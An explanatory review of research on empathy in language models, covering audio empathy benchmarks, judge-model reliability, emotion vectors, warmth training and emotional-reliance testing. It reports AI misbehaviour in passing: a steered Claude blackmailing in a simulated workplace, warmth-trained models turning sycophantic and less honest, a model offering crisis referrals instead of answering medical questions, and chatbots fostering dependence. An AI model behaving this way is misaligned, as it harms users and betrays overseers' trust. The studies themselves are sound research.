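Text leaves out tone of voice, which often carries the emotion. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can listen to speech, using 1,885 pairs of a recording and a written context. Some pairs have the same recording but different contexts, while others have the same words and context but a different tone of voice. "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems" might be a practical observation when the speaker is calm, but it suggests frustration when the speaker is angry.

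A judge model rated how much each model adapted its replies, from 1 to 6. The audio version of GPT-4o scored 4.9 and 4.4 on the two sets of recordings in which the context changed, but only 2.2 when the tone changed. All nine models adapted less to tone than to context. A new tone may call for a smaller change in the reply than a new context, but GPT-4o's low score suggests that it often replied to an angry speaker much as it would to an amused one.

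Qwen-Audio adapted most to tone, scoring 4.6, but mainly because it tended to analyse the recording instead of answering the speaker. Its replies were among the least natural of the nine. Lv and colleagues also found in text that a model can detect an emotion without responding to it as a conversation partner would.

### How reliable are the judges?

Many of these results depend on language models as judges, and some good evidence supports using them. Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared how experts, online workers and models rated 21 features of supportive conversations, drawn from four coding schemes. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model and the experts were less reliable on roughly the same features. Online workers agreed with the experts less than the model did.

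The comparison slightly favors the model, because the researchers compared the experts with one another individually but compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is easier to agree with. The online workers were also compared with the median and still did worse than the model, so the evidence that the model outperforms them is stronger than the evidence that it matches the experts.

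In *HEART*, model judges agreed with people on 78.7% of comparisons, and people agreed with one another on 79.5%. But the model judges, which came from three companies, agreed with one another on 85.9%. They probably share some preferences that people don't have, so adding more model judges won't necessarily bring the result closer to human opinion. Where human raters had no clear consensus, agreement between models and people fell to 61.3%, when guessing would give 50%. When models and people disagreed, the models tended to favour warm replies that could have been written to almost anyone.

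Zhang and colleagues tested whether judge models reward showy empathy. They replaced 98 replies with empty but emotional ones, full of platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. A judge model that only gave each reply a score rated the empty versions higher on average than the originals, and marked down only 25.5% of them. A judge that had to check specific criteria and give evidence marked down 85.9%, and the full EMPA method marked down 81.6%. The explicit criteria therefore seem to have solved this problem without EMPA's calculation of direction.

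The calculation helped more in judging whether a reply suited a particular person. Zhang and colleagues kept 251 replies the same but changed what the user needed so that the replies no longer fitted. The full method lowered the score in 72.5% of cases, compared with 46.2% for the criteria alone and 29.1% for the simple judge. A simple judge mostly gives a reply the same score whoever receives it, which is a serious fault in a test of empathy.

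A longer reply can seem more empathetic because it has more room for concern, interpretation and questions, even if its writer understands no more. One of the coding schemes that Kumar and colleagues examined rates how much effort the writer put in, and a long message looks like more effort. To control for length, *HEART* limited both people and models to three sentences. Lv and colleagues instead applied a length penalty, so an English reply of 300 to 480 words had to be clearly better than a shorter one to win.

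These choices may explain why GPT-5 came first in *HEART* and second to last in FACET's English conversations. *HEART*'s three-sentence limit left it no room for menus of options. FACET penalized long replies, and Lv and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge partly because it marked down correct but formulaic replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the nine models tested, although it didn't rank itself first. GPT-5's two results may therefore reflect what each test allowed and penalized more than how empathetic the model is.

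Length doesn't fully explain the scores. In the coaching experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that people who received feedback changed what they said but wrote hardly any more words than before, and their scores rose by about one standard deviation relative to the group without coaching.

Judges are much better at separating good support from bad than at ranking two good replies. Kumar and colleagues' judge model scored whole conversations on a scale more than 20 points wide. When two conversations were 10 points apart, people preferred the higher-scoring one 93% of the time. This fell to 73% at 5 points apart and to 51%, about chance, at 1 point.

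Luo and colleagues found a similar limit with speech. GPT-4o and people rated how supportive voices sounded, using the labels good, fair and poor. GPT-4o's rankings were consistent with people's 88.7% of the time, slightly more often than two people's rankings were with each other. The standard was lenient because it counted a tie as consistent with a one-point difference. On a five-point scale, consistency between models and people fell to 43%. People also preferred the voices of two Qwen models to GPT-4o's, while the model judges preferred GPT-4o's.

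Small gaps on a leaderboard therefore mean little. In *HEART*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet is less than two Elo points ahead of GPT-4.1 Mini, so readers probably wouldn't notice a consistent difference between their replies. The gap of more than 200 points between GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B is more meaningful, but it still only reflects how empathetic the replies sound to an outsider, because the people who had the problems never rated them.

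## Should a model's emotional responses match those of people?

A model should match people's emotional responses when it stands in for them in research, where it needs to reproduce the whole range of human reactions. Matching is the wrong goal when a model talks to a grieving user, because it has to work out how that particular user feels and reply in a way that helps, and the average person's reaction is a poor guide to both.

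There is a reasonable case for using the average human reaction as the target, as Huang and colleagues did in EmotionBench. A model that can predict how people usually react to an insult can also anticipate how a user will take bad news. Simulated participants in a study are useful only if they behave like people. Conversation also depends on shared expectations, and a cheerful reply will put off someone who has just mentioned a death.

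But a model can predict a person's emotional reaction without reporting the same one. A divorce lawyer can predict a client's jealousy without sharing it, and few patients would want a doctor who panicked as much as they did. Four older models showed no sign of envy at an acquaintance's bargain. Their responses differed from people's, but it is hard to see how this would harm a user. Huang and colleagues partly accepted this point, since they wanted models to stay calm as well as match people, and those goals conflict.

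An average can also be precise even when individuals differ widely. *Too Categorical to be Human* repeatedly split its American participants into two random halves, and the halves' average appraisals of each emotion correlated at 0.91. Individuals agreed much less about particular situations. A model could therefore match the average American's view of guilt and still misjudge many Americans, as well as people from cultures with different emotional norms.

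Imitating people's emotional responses can also mislead users. When a friend says "I'm heartbroken for you", the words suggest that the friend will come to the funeral and ring again next month, but the same words from a chatbot give the user no reason to expect either.

### Would matching scores mean the same thing?

Even if a model's scores matched people's, they might not reflect the same process. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the two main functions of human emotions are to help people interpret situations and to reorganize how they think and act in response. When a person is frightened, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body prepares for action. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the fear itself. They last longer than a reflex but fade as the danger passes.

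Goldenberg and Gross apply this account to Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They accept that Claude detects the emotional significance of a situation flexibly, but doubt that a consistent vector for each emotion is evidence of an emotional state. Brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion in people, so to Goldenberg and Gross, a consistent "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear means than fear itself.

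This objection is weaker than it first appears, because each vector is an average over many stories, so the method produces one direction per emotion no matter how much the individual cases vary. The finding that models appraise different instances of an emotion more uniformly than people do supports the objection better.

The argument about reorganization is more important. Goldenberg and Gross acknowledge that the vectors affect behaviour. In one simulated workplace, strengthening the "desperate" vector and suppressing the "calm" one raised Claude's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while steering the other way reduced it to 0%. But Goldenberg and Gross argue that the vectors influence the output just as any other feature of the context does. The model performs the same fixed sequence of computations for each word, and its attention doesn't narrow or its decisions speed up.

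They did not measure attention or speed in a model, however, and both could vary even if the model's structure is fixed. A language model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word counts, change with the text, so an emotional message could concentrate them on fewer words. It could also change how long a reasoning model works before answering. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* takes a more favourable view of the same research, suggesting that Claude's equivalents of emotions help it solve complex problems.

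Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. They point out that a threatened group has no single body but can still show collective fear, as its attention narrows and its decisions speed up. They would accept similar evidence from a model if the changes were sustained and affected several kinds of processing.

A person's PANAS score may come with narrowed attention and an urge to act, while a current model's may come only with a change in wording. If so, equal scores overstate how much the two have in common, and matching them is worthwhile only if it helps with a particular use.

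### One bereavement and three targets

Suppose a woman writes this message:

*My dad died three weeks ago, after eight years of dementia. I haven't cried. Last week I slept through the night for the first time in ages.*

A researcher might want a model to simulate how people in her position feel. Imagine that a survey finds 60% mainly sad, 25% mainly relieved and 15% mainly numb. A model that answers "sad" every time gives the most common answer but misrepresents the group. The size of the error is:

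**mismatch = ½ × sum of the differences between people's and the model's shares**

The differences are 40, 25 and 15 points, so the mismatch is 40 points, meaning that 40 of every 100 simulated answers would have to change to match the survey. For this use, the simulated answers should match the distribution of human answers, including the unusual ones.

TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) describes a project that simulated stress, sadness and anxiety in language models to help study mental illness, whose mechanisms are difficult to investigate. The team tested six models and ran each condition five times, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*. Repeated runs show how stable a model's answers are, but not whether they vary as people's do. Models' answers usually vary less than people's.

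A chatbot that receives the woman's message has a different task, because it needs to know how *she* feels. The survey is a useful starting point, but her own words should change the estimate. Suppose 40% of relieved people would write something like this, compared with 5% of sad people and 10% of numb people. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the survey:

**chance of relief = (0.25 × 0.40) ÷ (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10) ≈ 0.69**

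Relief was the main feeling for only a quarter of the group, but it is now the best guess for her. A model that matched the average would probably misread her. There is still a 31% chance that relief is not her main feeling, and she may well feel several things at once, so a good reply would leave room for her to correct it. To check the model's accuracy, researchers would need to ask her rather than a panel of other people.

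An accurate guess about someone's feelings can still make a bad reply. Telling a woman "You're relieved that your father is dead" might be true and leave her feeling ashamed. A better reply might say that relief is common after years of illness and doesn't mean she loved him any less, then ask how she has been. The aim here is to help her, so the reply should be judged by whether she feels less ashamed and is coping better a month later, rather than by how the model would rate its own sadness.

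Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, tried to build the user's reaction into training. A judge model scores how well the trained model understood the user, how well its reply expressed that understanding and how the user would probably receive it. The main reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores:

**reward = 3 ÷ (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)**

If the reply to the woman scored 0.9 each for understanding and expression but 0.3 for reception, the reward would be 0.54, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary average. A well-written reply that she would receive badly therefore earns much less reward. A separate penalty discourages repetition and flattery.

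This training raised a small Qwen model's score on a test of emotional intelligence from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100, and more than 70% of participants in a blinded study preferred its replies. But the training reward was based on GPT-4o-mini's estimates of how users would react. The preference study is better evidence, although people may prefer a reply that doesn't help them cope better weeks later.

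### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

Suppose the woman adds that she thinks a flu vaccine caused her father's dementia. A reply that avoids contradicting her might feel kind, but it would leave her with a false belief and perhaps put her off vaccines. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that training for warmth makes this kind of error more common.

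The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer while preserving their content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which called for empathy and validation but also for an informal style like that of "a trusted friend". Because the experiment tested all of these together, it can't show whether empathy itself caused the results.

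The researchers compared the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made.

| What the user's message included | Additional errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
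| The question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst-affected models and conditions, since the average for plain questions was 7.4. A developer who ran only standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics could miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points.

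To check whether any training on these conversations would cause errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on direct, unemotional ("cold") versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They conclude that warmth, not the training process, probably caused the warm models' extra errors.

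Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and used them to train three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table shows the average change in score across the three models, calculated from the paper's published results.

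| Test | Change after original replies (points) | Change after warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −13.3 | −8.0 |

Training on the original replies lowered test performance about as much as training on warm ones, and more in mathematics. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that the training text differed too much from the tests. The models learned from long, casual chats and then had to answer single questions of fact or reasoning.

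Both groups found that models trained to be warm became less accurate. When models were trained on the same kind of conversations without added warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues found little harm, while Shi and colleagues found about as much as with warmth.

Model size could explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of models with at least 32 billion parameters, and warm training reduced general knowledge only in their smallest model. Shi and colleagues used only small models and nearly ten times as many conversations. Distribution shift may therefore be the main problem for small models, and warmth the main problem for larger ones. Training the same models on original, warm and cold replies would test this, but neither group did so.

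Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself can reduce accuracy. When they gave GPT-4o-mini increasingly warm instructions, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. They didn't train the model for this test, so distribution shift in training can't explain the drop. But Llama's accuracy in mathematics rose with a warm prompt, so the effect depends on the model.

They also trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Warm replies then caused little loss of knowledge or mathematical ability, which supports their explanation. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. When the tone varied with the task, direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support, honesty fell by 8 points in the first model, rose by 20 in the second and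 fell by 6 in the third.

Their reply provides the least evidence on sycophancy, which was half of the original finding. Before any training, their three models already chose the user's stated opinion 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them more sycophantic. The questions were also about politics, philosophy and research, and often had no correct answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured agreement with false statements.

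The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than either title suggests. Training models to be warm in every situation can make them less accurate and honest, but some of the measured decline probably comes from the training data. Developers may be able to reduce both problems by choosing better examples and using warmth only where it suits the request. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful content. They also designed training data that pairs disagreeable users with warm, calming replies.

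A user's emotion can also make models less accurate even if they weren't trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added emotional statements to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes suggested crisis services instead of answering. If the bereaved woman asks whether dementia is hereditary, she needs an answer as well as sympathy.

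### How developers test for emotional reliance

A reply can be warm and accurate and still encourage someone to depend on a chatbot. OpenAI now tests for this separately. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines the concern as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

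OpenAI's test uses more than 1,000 conversations. A grading model checks whether each reply follows OpenAI's rules, such as supporting the user's relationships with other people. The updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so the 50% doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies were harmful.

Clinicians judged 507 replies and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The automated scores imply a larger improvement, with 94% fewer failures than the previous GPT-5. The two figures needn't match because they compare the new model with different older ones, but the clinicians' result is a reason not to rely on the automated score alone. Clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often, with agreement of 71% to 77% across OpenAI's mental health categories.

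OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* records that the test became part of the company's standard checks before release. OpenAI has since extended it to speech and to younger users. In the *GPT-Live* safety report, two new voice models scored 0.91 and 0.89 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.72 for each of the older models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate test for under-18s, on which Astra did better than its predecessor. Astra should not encourage users of any age to form dependent relationships with it, and it must also avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers.

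These tests measure something quite different from empathy. Consider two replies to the bereaved woman:

- *I'm so sorry. Eight years of caring for him must have worn you out. I understand you in a way your family can't, and you'll always have me.*
- *Please contact a bereavement service.*

The longer reply would probably score well for empathy because it expresses concern and interprets her situation, but it should fail a reliance test because it sets the chatbot above her family. The short reply should pass that test even though it shows almost no empathy. The test described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* measures only whether a reply avoids content that the company's policies forbid, so a high score doesn't mean the reply is supportive.

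Even OpenAI's example of a good reply is debatable. In the example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model replies that it is "really glad" they enjoy their conversations, encourages them to connect with others, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer criticized the closing question for inviting further conversation and, in effect, asking for a compliment.

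Anthropic's researchers found emotional attachment to Claude in about 1 in 1,200 real conversations and dependency in about 1 in 2,500, according to The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru*. These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count users and messages. In Anthropic's tests of how Claude responds to people in crisis, described in its *Protecting well-being of users*, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests that involved a clear risk. However, a model could handle a crisis well and still encourage dependence.

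None of these scores measures what happens to users afterwards. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT that looked at this in 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* explains that the researchers assigned participants to particular kinds of conversation. If participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond that, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.
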